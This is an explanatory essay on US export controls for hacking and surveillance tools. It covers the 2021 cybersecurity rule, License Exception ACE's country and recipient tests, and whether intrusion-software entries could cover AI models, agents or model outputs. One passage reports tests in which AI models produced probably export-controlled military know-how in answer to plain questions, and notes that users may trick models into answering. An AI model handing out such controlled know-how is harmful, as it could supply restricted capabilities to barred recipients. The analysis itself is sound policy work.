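# Recipient-based export controls on cyber tools, License Exception ACE, and their fit for AI model weights

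## US export controls and how the cybersecurity rule came about

Export controls are laws that limit what people may send out of a country, to whom, and for what use. In the United States, the State Department controls weapons, and the Commerce Department controls "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. Commerce does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. In October 2021, BIS issued a rule that added some hacking and network-surveillance tools to its control list. The rule also created License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports), which lets exporters send those tools to most of the world without applying for a license. Whether a sale qualifies depends mostly on the buyer.

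Commerce has since used the EAR on AI models twice. A January 2025 rule selected models by the amount of computation used to train them, and a June 2026 order named two Anthropic models. The 2021 rule is instead based on recipients, and judging whether it would suit AI models with hacking ability requires some knowledge of the export control system.

### The order in which an exporter meets the rules

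BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, itself part of the regulations, has 29 steps, though most exporters need far fewer. An exporter's obligations depend almost entirely on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Suppose a company in Virginia sells a program that delivers "intrusion software" and directs it once it is inside a target. Intrusion software evades monitoring or defeats a device's protections to extract or change data, or to alter how a program runs. Suppose also that the company's program has none of the encryption features that would move it to another part of the control list.

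The company must first determine whether the program is "subject to the EAR." Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover everything in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made items that contain enough controlled American content or are made using American technology. They exclude items that another agency alone controls, such as weapons controlled by the State Department. If the program is subject to the EAR, the company must work through the remaining questions to find out whether it needs a license.

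Published software and technology also fall outside the EAR. ("Technology" here means, roughly, the information needed to develop, produce or use something.) The current exclusion, in eCFR's *Published*, covers unclassified software or technology that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it further, and posting it on an open website is enough. Results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish are also excluded, but they come back under the EAR once a company decides to keep them proprietary. BIS still controls some published encryption software and published files that let a computer-controlled machine make a firearm frame or receiver, but it made no such exception for hacking tools. A buyer whom the rule would bar from purchasing a tool can therefore download a published one freely.

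The exporter next classifies its product using the Commerce Control List, the US list of controlled items. Each entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The Virginia program falls under 4D004, where the 4 stands for computers and the D for software. An A in place of the D would mean equipment, and an E would mean technology. The exporter is responsible for any mistake, but it has a right to ask BIS for a classification, which BIS must provide. Items that are subject to the EAR but match no entry go into a residual class, EAR99.

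Each entry gives one or more reasons for control. In a table called the Country Chart, an X where the column for a reason meets the row for a country means that the export needs a license. Entry 4D004 is controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons, and the national security column that applies to it has an X for every country except Canada. So at this stage, sales to a software firm in Poland and to a ministry in China both need a license.

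A license exception can remove that requirement. It is a standing permission with conditions, which may concern the item, the country, the recipient or the use. The exporter decides for itself whether it meets them, without advance approval from BIS. By citing an exception in its electronic export filing, it certifies that the transaction qualifies. If several exceptions fit, it may use any of them, and BIS advises reading the broadest ones first. ACE would cover the Virginia company's sale to the Polish firm but not the one to the Chinese ministry. If no exception fits, the company applies for a license or gives up the sale.

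Some prohibitions apply to everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items that no list entry describes, and license exceptions generally do not overcome them. Exporters may not deal with people whom BIS has stripped of export privileges, may not supply certain end uses and end users without a license, and may not proceed with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. The official sequence puts these checks at steps 12 to 18, before the search for an exception, so that exporters do not work to qualify for an exception they cannot use. Even an ordinary product is therefore subject to checks on its recipient. ACE differs in how much of the ordinary licensing decision depends on such checks.

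### Country groups, deemed exports and letters to single companies

License exceptions usually refer to lists of countries that BIS maintains, called *Country Groups*, rather than naming countries individually. Group A contains partners, mostly members of the international export control regimes. Group D contains countries of concern under five headings: national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological (D:3), missile technology (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5). Group E contains Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, listed either as supporters of terrorism (E:1) or as subject to a unilateral embargo (E:2).

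A country can be on a partner list and a list of concern at the same time. When BIS issued the 2021 rule, Israel was in A:6, one of the partner lists, and also in D:2, D:3 and D:4; Taiwan was in A:6 and D:3. Cyprus was then in A:6 and D:5, and has since left Group D. BIS (2026) removed Cambodia from D:5 on February 3, 2026, in a conforming change after the White House announced the end of the arms embargo on the country. When a country is added to or removed from a group, the coverage of any license exception written in terms of that group changes without an edit to the exception itself. This saves BIS much redrafting, but exporters have to check the lists again for each sale.

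If a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person who is also in the United States, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Showing someone a design or talking with them counts as a release if it reveals the technology. The rule covers source code, which people can read and modify, but not object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs.

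The deemed export rules can be the most intrusive part of the system for employers of foreign engineers. In May 2025, when BIS was halting many exports connected with China, a consultant said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports With More to Come, Sources Say* (2025) that the measures also applied to deemed export licenses. A foreign employee working under such a license might have to change projects or stop doing the job, and the consultant imagined that some firms would have to fire people.

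BIS can also impose a license requirement on an individual company by sending it an "is-informed" letter. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) describes this letter as a notice of additional license requirements for specific items going to specific entities or destinations, or for specific activities of US persons. The letter also sets the policy for reviewing applications, which, according to Venable's *BIS Issues Guidance* (2024), may range from case-by-case evaluation to a presumption of denial.

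BIS can send an is-informed letter about an item that was not previously controlled. In 2022, it sent such letters to chip companies before issuing its October 7 rule on exports to China. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023), a trade lawyer called the letters a way to "get ahead of" the bureau's own rulemaking on emerging technologies. For certain foreign-made items, the regulations require one of two senior officials to give or direct the notice, which may be oral if a written version follows within two working days.

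### From the Wassenaar decision to the final rule

The cybersecurity rule developed slowly, beginning with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (41 in 2015, 42 by 2021) that agree by consensus on lists of arms and dual-use items and then put those lists into their own law. In December 2013 the group added two kinds of surveillance technology. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) describes them as internet monitoring centers and the targeted spyware known as "state trojans". The agreed text covered more than spyware sold to governments. It applied to the equipment and programs used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and to the technology for developing such software.

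BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), published on May 20, proposed putting these controls into American law. Exports to every destination except Canada would need a license, and almost no license exceptions would apply, apart from those for some exports to or on behalf of the US government. Many of the products had been exported under an exception for encryption items, which would no longer cover them. BIS could also demand the parts of the source code that carried out the controlled functions.

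Recipients already mattered in this plan, but only after an exporter had applied. BIS would look favorably on applications to supply:

- US companies and their subsidiaries outside the most sensitive countries
- foreign commercial partners in a group of close allies
- the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom

BIS would judge other applications case by case and consider human rights, among other factors. It would apply a presumption of denial to any item that had or supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence on a machine, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. BIS expected to issue broad licenses for some types of recipients to make up for the lost exception. It also acknowledged that it did not know how the rule would affect business, and asked companies how many more applications they would have to file,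 how many of those would be for deemed exports, and whether the rule would harm legitimate research.

BIS received almost 300 comments, including *Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation on the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2015), which the digital rights group filed on July 20, the last day. BIS later identified three main complaints. Many commenters said the entries were too broad and, as a technical matter, failed to describe the items that governments meant to control. The proposal partly supports this complaint, since BIS itself said the entries included penetration-testing products, which security firms use to attack a client's network and find its weak points before someone else does. Many also objected that the rule would place a heavy and unnecessary licensing burden on legitimate transactions that helped cybersecurity.

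The most consequential complaint was that the control on technology for developing intrusion software could cripple legitimate research. BIS had described that technology as including proprietary research on computer vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, which researchers share across borders every day. Under the deemed export rule, explaining an unpublished exploit to a foreign colleague in the United States could also have required a license.

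The entries followed international wording, and the United States chose not to patch its proposal at home. It went back to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate the wording, and in December 2017 the group published the result, with three significant changes:

- The phrase "command and control" entered the entries for equipment and software, where the earlier text had spoken of "operation" and "communication". The aim was to pick out tools that people can use maliciously.
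- A note excluded technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response" from the control on technology for developing intrusion software.
- Another note excluded products designed for, and limited to, providing basic software updates and upgrades, since an updater also reaches into a machine and changes how its programs run.

These changes addressed the complaints about breadth and research, but firms selling products that remained on the list would still have had to apply for a license for every customer outside Canada. BIS dealt with that problem itself, through a license exception.

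BIS published the new rule on October 21, 2021, as an interim final rule, which lets an agency put a rule in place and take comments afterward. The notice (Federal Register 2021, volume 86, page 58205) controlled the tools for national security and anti-terrorism reasons and dropped the regional stability control on which the 2015 review policy had rested. BIS wrote that License Exception ACE was "necessary to avoid impeding legitimate cybersecurity research and incident response activities". Exporters no longer had to apply for a license when the customer was a favored one, which under the 2015 policy would have improved an application's chances. BIS estimated in the same notice that the rule would produce 170 additional license applications a year.

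BIS's *Commerce Tightens Export Controls on Items Used in Surveillance of Private Citizens* (2021), a press release issued the same day, quoted Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo calling the rule "an appropriately tailored approach" and said it would help keep US companies from "fueling authoritarian practices". Industry lawyers were less critical than in 2015. Wiley's *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021) called the new version "more targeted and precise" but urged companies to comment if it still threatened to stifle research.

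BIS received only 12 comments this time, down from almost 300, which suggests that the renegotiation and the exception had resolved most of the objections. Some commenters found the rule hard to apply. They called the definition of a government end user vague and the double negatives in the restrictions confusing. One company warned that researchers would have to check a person's government ties before talking to them. The interim rule took effect on March 7, 2022, after BIS postponed it from January 19 to prepare guidance.

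BIS published the final rule on May 26, 2022 (Federal Register 2022, vol. 87, p. 31948). It kept the earlier structure but added a detailed list of bodies that count as government end users and rewrote the restrictions in a simpler order. BIS declined to drop the license requirement for people acting on a government's behalf, reasoning that governments of concern could otherwise obtain the tools through individuals. It acknowledged that exporters would sometimes have to check affiliations as a result. BIS also narrowed a passage that had allowed more exports to some countries than it intended.

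BIS also closed a loophole. ACE bars sales when the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission. The encryption exception had no such bar, so an exporter could have added encryption to a hacking tool, reclassified it as an encryption item, and shipped it under that exception. BIS added an equivalent bar to the encryption exception. Classifying products by function leaves such loopholes because a product with two functions can fit two entries with different conditions.

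### Selecting by item, by threshold or by recipient

An export control can define the items it covers by what they are or do. Entry 4D004, for example, covers software for delivering and steering intrusion software. A control can also set a threshold, so that an item is covered once some measured number passes a limit. Or it can depend on who the recipient is, where they are, and what they intend to do.

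The Commerce Control List mixes these methods, sometimes within one entry. As the Federal Register reprinted it in October 2021, entry 4D001 covered software for developing the equipment behind intrusion software, regardless of how powerful that equipment was. It also covered software for developing computers faster than 15 "weighted teraflops", a measure of peak speed in trillions of calculations per second. One of the license exceptions did not let exporters send software for developing computers faster than 29 weighted teraflops to countries in group A:6.

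In January 2025, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* added an entry for AI model weights, 4E091, to the technology entries. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. They are stored as files, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model and train it further without the developer's help. In the rule, BIS pointed to the risk that weights would leave the country "due to their digital nature". GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted that the control was new. It applied only to the weights of the most advanced models.

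The number is training compute, the total count of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The teraflops in 4D001 instead measure how fast a computer can work. The January 2025 rule set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Training compute does not measure what the finished model can do, and Jenner & Block call the threshold "a proxy for a model's capabilities".

That rule combined an item, a threshold and a set of destinations. The cybersecurity rule has no threshold and instead describes what an item does and sets conditions on who receives it. A crude intrusion platform and a very good one therefore fall under the same entry, and whether either needs a license depends on the customer.

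## Which hacking tools the rule covers, and whether AI models are among them

License Exception ACE applies to ten entries, or parts of entries, on the Commerce Control List. eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* lists them as "cybersecurity items". Half concern intrusion software and half systems for watching internet traffic on a national scale. The table gives the relevant part of each entry in plainer terms, and the full wording is in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*.

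| Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 4A005 | Systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software |
| 4D004 | Software specially designed or modified for the same functions |
| 4D001.a | Software for developing or producing 4A005 or 4D004 items |
| 4E001.a | Technology for developing, producing or using any of the items above |
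| 4E001.c | Technology for developing intrusion software itself |
| 5A001.j | Systems that search the traffic of a large network for individuals and map their relationships |
| 5B001.a | Equipment for developing or producing 5A001.j systems |
| 5D001.a | Software for developing, producing or using 5A001.j systems |
| 5D001.c | Software that gives equipment the functions of a 5A001.j system |
| 5E001.a | Technology for developing, producing or using 5A001.j systems, apart from merely operating them |

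### Why the rule covers the platform and leaves out the exploit

BIS defines intrusion software as software designed or modified to avoid detection by a device's monitoring tools, such as antivirus products and firewalls, or to defeat its protective countermeasures, such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a sealed-off part of the machine. The software must also either extract or change data, or alter how a program runs so that outside instructions can execute. Phones and smart meters count as devices. The definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software and the asset-tracking software that companies install on their own machines.

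The ten entries cover programs that build an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), deliver it to a target, or send it commands once it is inside. They do not cover intrusion software itself, which BIS places in the residual class EAR99 in its *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022). BIS also states there that an unpublished exploit is not a cybersecurity item. BIS (2022) justified the controls by saying that such tools could be used for "surveillance, espionage, or other actions" that disrupt a network.

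This distinction matters most to researchers, who send exploits to software makers to prove that a flaw is real. According to BIS, a researcher may privately send an unpublished exploit to a foreign vendor without authorization, and the bureau would not ask license applicants to reveal a zero-day. A control on platforms mainly affects the firms that sell them, and those firms can check who their customers are.

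The line between platform and exploit can blur because some malware, once on a machine, can deliver and control further malware. BIS treats such a program as intrusion software, which leaves it uncontrolled even though it does what 4D004 describes. An engineer may send an exploit abroad freely, but under entry 4E001.c she may need a license to explain to a foreign colleague how to write one, unless the exchange serves to fix a flaw or respond to an incident. The State Department's munitions list, which takes precedence over the EAR, may cover military exploits.

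A note to 4D004 excludes software updaters that meet two conditions. The update must run only with authorization from the receiving system's owner or administrator, and the updated program must not be intrusion software or a 4D004 tool. A phone maker's updater meets both conditions. Malware disguised as an update fails the first because it lacks real authorization, and a vendor's upgrade to its own hacking platform fails the second because the upgraded platform is still a 4D004 tool.

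No entry sets a minimum level of hacking performance. Paragraph 4A005.z comes closest to an exception, adding further license requirements for hacking equipment that also contains chips above the limits for advanced computing. Equipment without such chips still falls under 4A005. Numerical limits need updating. For example, the limit in 4D001's separate paragraph on software for developing fast computers rose from 15 weighted teraflops in October 2021 to 24 by August 2026.

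The surveillance entry is much narrower, because a system must do everything on a list to fall under 5A001.j. It must:

- work on a "carrier class" network, which BIS describes as a backbone handling the data of an entire city or country
- analyze traffic at the application layer, the level of emails and web pages
- extract selected content and metadata, and index them

The maker must also have designed the system to search by "hard selectors", such as a name, email address or phone number, and to map the relationships of a person or group. BIS has not put a figure on "carrier class", because backbones vary in size, but it says the entry does not cover firewalls or systems for a campus or neighborhood. Selling the parts separately does not necessarily avoid the control, because the EAR also prohibit exporting equipment that the exporter intends to become part of such a system, as BIS noted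 when it first proposed the entry in the Federal Register (2015).

### Four products under the rule

A commercial penetration-testing platform is the standard case for 4D004. BIS says the entries cover testing tools designed or modified to launch exploits or other malware that meets the definition of intrusion software. The classification does not change if the customer only tests networks with permission. However, BIS classifies many of these platforms as encryption items, under 5D002, because they have usable functions for cracking passwords or encrypting their data. If the manufacturer removes or securely disables those functions, or has not yet activated them, the product falls under 4D004. Even when a finished platform is an encryption item, the company's source code and technology for it may fall under the cyber entries, because BIS assesses the parts that deal with intrusion software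 separately.

A published open-source framework may do everything that the commercial platform does and still be outside the EAR. BIS applies this distinction to tools that "jailbreak" phones by removing the manufacturer's restrictions. A commercial tool specially designed to deliver jailbreaking exploits would fall under 4D004, while a publicly available one would not be subject to the EAR. A company that builds a proprietary product on an open framework cannot rely on the framework's publication to keep the unpublished parts of its product outside the EAR.

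The rule does not cover vulnerability scanners, because they find weaknesses without exploiting them or extracting data. BIS says the same of port scanners, packet sniffers and any testing tool that its maker did not design to avoid detection by monitoring tools. The statement about detection is looser than the regulation, because a program that is not designed to avoid detection can also meet the definition of intrusion software by defeating protective countermeasures.

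An operator uses a spyware control server to direct implants on victims' phones and collect their data. The server fits 4A005 and its software fits 4D004, unless the State Department's list covers them. The implant is intrusion software and therefore EAR99. A US seller would need a license or a license exception to send the server abroad. The seller would generally not need either under the control list to send the implant alone, although the EAR's prohibitions on particular users and uses would still apply.

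### Applying "specially designed" to AI models

BIS has published no ruling on whether 4A005, 4D004 or 4E001 covers an AI model, so any answer has to come from applying text that governments wrote with other products in mind. The word "generation", for example, was already in the 2015 proposal. Under a literal reading, a model that writes a working exploit generates intrusion software. BIS has not defined "generation" in the EAR or in its FAQs, so it is unclear whether the word covers writing new code on request or only assembling malware from a kit. If it covers both, whether a model is controlled depends mostly on the phrase "specially designed".

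BIS defines "specially designed" in two stages. The first covers an item if, as a result of its development, it has properties "peculiarly responsible" for the function that the entry describes. It also covers software for use in or with a commodity on the list. The second stage releases some software that would otherwise qualify. One release is for software developed as a general-purpose product, with no knowledge that it was for use with a particular commodity or type of commodity. Another is for software developed for use with both controlled and ordinary products. A company claiming either release needs documents from the time of development, such as design information, marketing plans or contracts.

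BIS illustrates "peculiarly responsible" with a garage door opener, whose encoded electrical signal could in principle set off an explosive. The opener is not specially designed for that purpose, because its range is short and its encoding is simpler than detonation equipment usually requires. A device with a longer range and signals specific to blasting caps would be specially designed.

A general-purpose model that can write exploits resembles the garage door opener in that the same ability serves many harmless purposes, here including ordinary programming. But the opener escapes control partly because it would do the dangerous job badly, and a developer whose model writes exploits as well as a specialist can't make that argument. The general-purpose release gives the developer a stronger argument, because a developer may know from safety tests that its model can hack without having developed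 the model for use with a particular type of product.

A general-purpose model probably falls outside 4D004, but the developer's records matter as much as the model's abilities. If those records describe deliberate training on exploitation, or a plan to sell the model to teams that attack networks, the developer will find it harder to argue that the model is general-purpose.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a copy of the same model specifically to write exploits that evade antivirus products. Entry 4D004 covers software specially designed "or modified" for the listed functions, and this looks like such a modification because the extra training gives the copy properties that the original lacked. The training plan and data, as documents from the time of development, would also defeat a claim of general purpose. The general-purpose release may not even apply to "modified" software, because it is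 part of the definition of "specially designed".

Under a note to the EAR's definition of technology, modifying the design of an existing item creates a new item, so the original model would keep its own classification after a company fine-tuned a copy. The purpose of the fine-tuning also matters, because a copy trained only to find flaws and propose repairs would be closer to a vulnerability scanner.

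It is unclear whether a file of weights is "software." BIS defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute or that someone can convert into executable form. Weights are numbers that a separate program reads. A package containing both the weights and the program that runs them includes software, but weights alone fit the definition less easily. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule, listed weights among the technology entries, which suggests that BIS saw them as technology.

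If weights are technology, the relevant entry is 4E001 rather than 4D004. The general-purpose release would not apply, because it covers software and physical parts but not technology. The main limit is then the definition of technology, which covers information "necessary" for developing, producing or using an item. A supporter of control could argue that an attack model's weights contain information for developing intrusion software, as 4E001.c requires. An opponent could reply that the weights are not necessary for this, since people wrote exploits long before such models existed. The definition also lists "models" as a form that technology can take, but alongside blueprints, plans and diagrams, so the word gives little support to either side.

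A developer can build an agent system around a model by writing ordinary code that lets the model scan a network, choose an exploit, deliver it and send commands to whatever it has installed. That code is software on any reading. If the developer designed it to deliver or control intrusion software, it falls under 4D004, regardless of which model it calls or whether the model leaves the country with it. BIS defines a "system" as a combination of items that operate together to perform a function, so an agent sold with its own servers could also fall under 4A005.

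The general-purpose model inside the purpose-built agent would not become a cybersecurity item merely because someone connected it to attack software, provided its developer could document a release. For the same reason, the rule would probably not cover a general coding agent that a user turns to hacking. Of the three products, the purpose-built agent fits the existing entries most easily, even though the model may supply most of its hacking ability.

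The rule treats agents as it treats older tools, with some strange results. A purpose-built agent with usable encryption may become an encryption item, and one that its developer publishes is outside the EAR. An agent that copies itself onto a target, hides there and directs other malware could meet the definition of intrusion software. If it did, it would not be a cybersecurity item under BIS's 2022 reading.

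Commerce's June 2026 order against two Anthropic models did not settle how the cyber entries apply. Cyber Security News reports that the order relied on a statute about emerging and foundational technologies and on section 744.22(b) of the EAR. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the EAR basis was the risk of diversion to military-intelligence uses or users. Neither power required Commerce to classify the models as hacking tools. Mayer Brown also considered it novel for Commerce to assert jurisdiction over an AI model as an item, rather than over its weights or source code.

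### Whether a model's answers are controlled technology

A foreign user may be able to obtain controlled information without holding the weights, because a hosted model's answers are text and code. Whether the cyber entries cover an answer depends largely on its form. An exploit that meets the definition of intrusion software is not a cybersecurity item, even if a model wrote it. A working command-and-control program could fall under 4D004. An explanation of how to get around a particular defense and build an exploit could be technology for developing intrusion software, under 4E001.c. When an answer contains both an exploit and an explanation of how to build it, the rule might therefore cover the explanation but not the code.

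BIS says that the control does not cover less specific information, such as descriptions of attackers' tactics, the names of products that people believe contain a flaw, or accounts of how someone discovered a vulnerability.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that export controls already apply to what models produce. The EAR define technology by its content, so it does not matter whether a person or a model produced the information. The article identifies the company that developed and deployed the model as the exporter, at least where the weights are closed and one company does both, and the foreign user as the recipient. The EAR define an exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of items abroad, and the company decides who has access and what safeguards apply. Civil liability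 is strict, so the company could still be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering.

One objection is that models learn largely from public text, which the EAR exclude from control. Just Security accepts that many answers will qualify for the exclusion, but argues that a model can also combine scattered facts into guidance that no published source contains. Sending that guidance to one user does not publish it. This argument is strong for exploits. If a model works out how to attack an unreported flaw, the exclusion is unlikely to cover the method.

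The article's evidence is about weapons, not hacking. The Law Reform Institute worked with an expert on the State Department's rules to test models from four leading US developers across several categories of military items. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category, in response to plain questions and without jailbreaks. The testers did not build the items to check whether the information was accurate, and they describe the work as a proof of concept. The results support the general claim that models can produce controlled know-how, but the tests did not cover 4E001.c.

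The least certain part of the argument is who counts as the exporter. The EAR's definition of an exporter fits a company that decides to send a particular item, but an AI developer does not know what an answer will contain until a user asks for it. Just Security concedes that the developer's control is imperfect and presents its reading as the most defensible "as a practical matter".

A developer might also argue that answering prompts is a service, and BIS has said that the EAR do not control services. The developer could add that, according to BIS, running penetration-testing software from a US server is not an export, even when the client is abroad. The argument has limits, because BIS made an exception in its statement about services for any associated export of controlled software or technical data. An answer that teaches the user how to develop an exploit could be such an export.

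Complying would also be difficult, which is a reason to doubt that BIS would enforce the rule in full against every answer a model gives, though it does not change what the text covers. Classifying technical information can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can misstate. For 4E001.c, the developer might also need to know whether the user is responsible for fixing the flaw, since the rule excludes exchanges with people who are. Just Security concludes that developers cannot make these decisions reliably in real time, cannot block every controlled subject without severely impairing their products, and risk breaking the law if they do neither.

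Just Security reports that neither BIS nor the State Department has issued authoritative guidance on model outputs. It proposes that they focus on the most sensitive subjects and consider what foreign models can already produce.

The same reading of the law would apply inside AI companies, where employees often use models that lack the public version's safeguards. An answer containing controlled technology could be a deemed export if the employee who receives it is a foreign national. Just Security considers the technology control plans that universities and defense contractors already use a workable precedent. An AI company's plan would include logs of how staff use internal models, personnel screening, limits on digital and physical access, and regular audits.

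## How License Exception ACE decides who may receive a tool

Whether License Exception ACE covers the sale of a cybersecurity item depends on the destination, the kind of recipient and the intended use. The codified text, which eCFR displayed as current on August 6, 2026, authorizes exports of cybersecurity items in general and then withdraws that permission in a list of restrictions. An exporter can work through the list as four questions:

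1. Is the destination in Country Group E:1 or E:2? If so, ACE is unavailable for every recipient.
2. Is the recipient a "government end user" of a country anywhere in Group D? If so, ACE is unavailable, with two narrow exceptions for countries that are also in A:6.
3. Is the recipient a private party located in a D:1 or D:5 country? If so, ACE covers only deemed exports, vulnerability disclosure, incident response, and transfers of intrusion items to a "favorable treatment cybersecurity end user" such as a bank.
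4. Does the exporter know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system without permission from the system's owner, operator or administrator? If so, ACE is unavailable, whatever the earlier answers were.

An exporter that gets past all four may ship without a license, unless a prohibition that applies to everything under the EAR blocks the export. If ACE doesn't cover the export, the exporter can still apply for a license or try another exception. License Exception GOV covers certain exports to US government agencies and personnel. License Exception TMP covers "tools of the trade" that people take abroad for work. BIS gives the example of a tester who takes a laptop with penetration-testing software to a client's site. TMP can cover this in any country outside E:1.

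### Results by country and recipient

BIS lists each group's members in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. In August 2026, Group D had 47 members, four of which (Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria) were also in Group E. The table gives the result for each combination, assuming the exporter has no reason to expect unauthorized use.

| Destination | Government end user | Favorable treatment end user | Other private recipient | Private employee in the US who is a national of that country |
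|---|---|---|---|---|
| E:1 or E:2: Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria | No | No | No | No |
| D:1 or D:5, such as China, Kazakhstan and Vietnam | No | Yes for intrusion items; surveillance items only for disclosure or incident response | Only for disclosure or incident response | Yes |
| D:2, D:3 or D:4 only, and also A:6: Israel, Taiwan | No, with two exceptions for police, courts and the national incident response team | Yes | Yes | Yes |
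| D:2, D:3 or D:4 only, such as Pakistan, Qatar and Saudi Arabia | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neither D nor E, such as France, India and the United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

License Exception ACE restricts government users in countries listed under any of Group D's five headings, but it restricts private firms only in countries listed under D:1 (national security) or D:5 (arms embargo). *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022) confirms that private users in countries listed only under D:2, D:3 or D:4 face no restriction of their own. A security consultancy in Riyadh can therefore buy a hacking platform for its own use without a license, while the Saudi interior ministry can't. A firm that buys on the ministry's behalf counts as part of the government.

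License Exception ACE bars government end users "of" a Group D country and private parties "located in" a D:1 or D:5 country. On the natural reading, China's embassy in Paris is still a Chinese government end user. A Chinese security company's subsidiary in Germany is a private party in Germany and can receive the tool, as long as it is not acting for the Chinese state or passing the tool back to China.

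BIS has used a stricter test for computing power than ACE uses for cyber tools. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued in November, restricts exports to overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. It also requires those involved to check for direct or indirect ownership from those places. ACE has no headquarters test for private firms, so moving the purchase to an office in another country can change whether the exception applies.

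The fourth question applies to every cell in the table, including sales to allied governments. The owner, operator or administrator of the target system must agree to the intrusion, and ACE makes no exception for a court warrant. A sale to French police who want to test their own network qualifies, but it appears to need a license if the exporter knows they will use the platform to break into suspects' phones, even though the hacking may be lawful in France. ACE suits defensive testing much better than police or intelligence work. How much an exporter must find out about a customer before it has "reason to know" is a separate question.

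### Who counts as a government

Under ACE, a government end user is any national, regional or local body that performs a governmental function or service. People and organizations acting for such a body also count.

BIS applied the definition to a training event in a D:1 country. An American security professional plans to train a private corporate partner's cyber defenders there, then learns that a few government officials will attend, perhaps with technical experts known to advise that government. ACE covers releasing controlled material to the partner's defenders. The trainer needs a license to release it to the officials or their outside advisers, because BIS treats both as government end users.

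The list of examples that BIS added to the definition in May 2022 has seven entries:

- international governmental organizations
- research institutions that a government operates
- "more-sensitive government end users"
- "less-sensitive government end users"
- utilities, including telecommunications and internet providers
- transport hubs and services, such as airlines, ports and railways
- retail or wholesale firms that make, distribute or provide items or services on the Wassenaar Arrangement's munitions list

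Utilities, transport businesses and munitions firms count only if a government owns or operates them, wholly or in part.

BIS took the "more-sensitive" and "less-sensitive" classes from its encryption rules and listed both in the May 2022 Federal Register notice. The more sensitive bodies include armed forces, intelligence agencies, national police, courts, legislatures, customs services, prisons and central banks. The less sensitive ones include local police and fire services, and national agencies for the census, weather, patents, museums, postal services, tourism, and pilgrimage and religious affairs. Unlike License Exception ENC, the encryption exception, ACE treats the two classes the same, so Qatar's national weather service faces the same restriction as its army.

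This breadth makes the rule simpler to apply, because an exporter does not have to judge how dangerous a particular agency is. The rule also requires licenses for sales that seem to carry little risk. The less sensitive class includes agencies that provide public and higher education, which seems to cover a state university in Jordan that wants to test its own network.

The scheme is hard to apply to international organizations because the restriction covers government end users "of" a Group D country, and an organization with many member states does not obviously belong to any one of them.

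#### The ownership test

For the purposes of ACE, a government partly owns or operates a business if a foreign government or governmental authority beneficially owns or controls, directly or indirectly, 25 percent or more of the voting securities, or has the authority to appoint a majority of the board of directors. A state with a single share and the right to appoint four of seven directors would meet the test.

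The test covers only utilities, transport businesses and munitions firms. A government's 40 percent stake in a carmaker does not by itself make the carmaker a government end user. But the list is illustrative, so the exporter must still ask whether the carmaker provides a governmental function or acts on the state's behalf.

The 25 percent line matters more in some countries than in others. A Saudi telecom operator with a 24 percent state stake is a private party outside D:1 and D:5, so ACE covers a sale to it. If the state holds 25 percent, the operator is a government end user in Group D, and ACE does not cover the sale. Kazakhstan is in D:1, so an exporter needs a license for an ordinary sale to an operator there with either stake. A stake below 25 percent matters there mainly because it leaves ACE available for vulnerability disclosure and incident response.

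The test leaves two points unclear. It refers to "a foreign government or governmental authority", and BIS has not said whether an exporter should add together the stakes of, say, a national investment fund and a provincial government. The test also does not require the owner to be the government of the country where the business operates. If the Chinese state owned 30 percent of a Polish telecom operator, the operator would be a government end user, but it is unclear whether it would be one "of" Poland or "of" China. ACE would cover the sale only in the first case. BIS's FAQs do not address either point because the bureau wrote them in February 2022, before it added the test.

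#### The exceptions for Israel and Taiwan

Two exceptions allow some transfers to government bodies in Group D countries that are also in A:6. Israel and Taiwan are now the only countries in both groups.

One exception covers "digital artifacts", meaning software, technology or other items that someone finds on an information system and that show activity related to its compromise or use. An exporter may send them to police or judicial bodies for a criminal or civil investigation or prosecution of an incident involving the systems of a favorable treatment end user. Suppose intruders break into a private bank in Tel Aviv, and an American response firm recovers part of their attack platform from the bank's servers. The firm can send what it found to the Israeli police, but it can't use this exception to send its own testing platform or to send artifacts from an attack on an Israeli carmaker.

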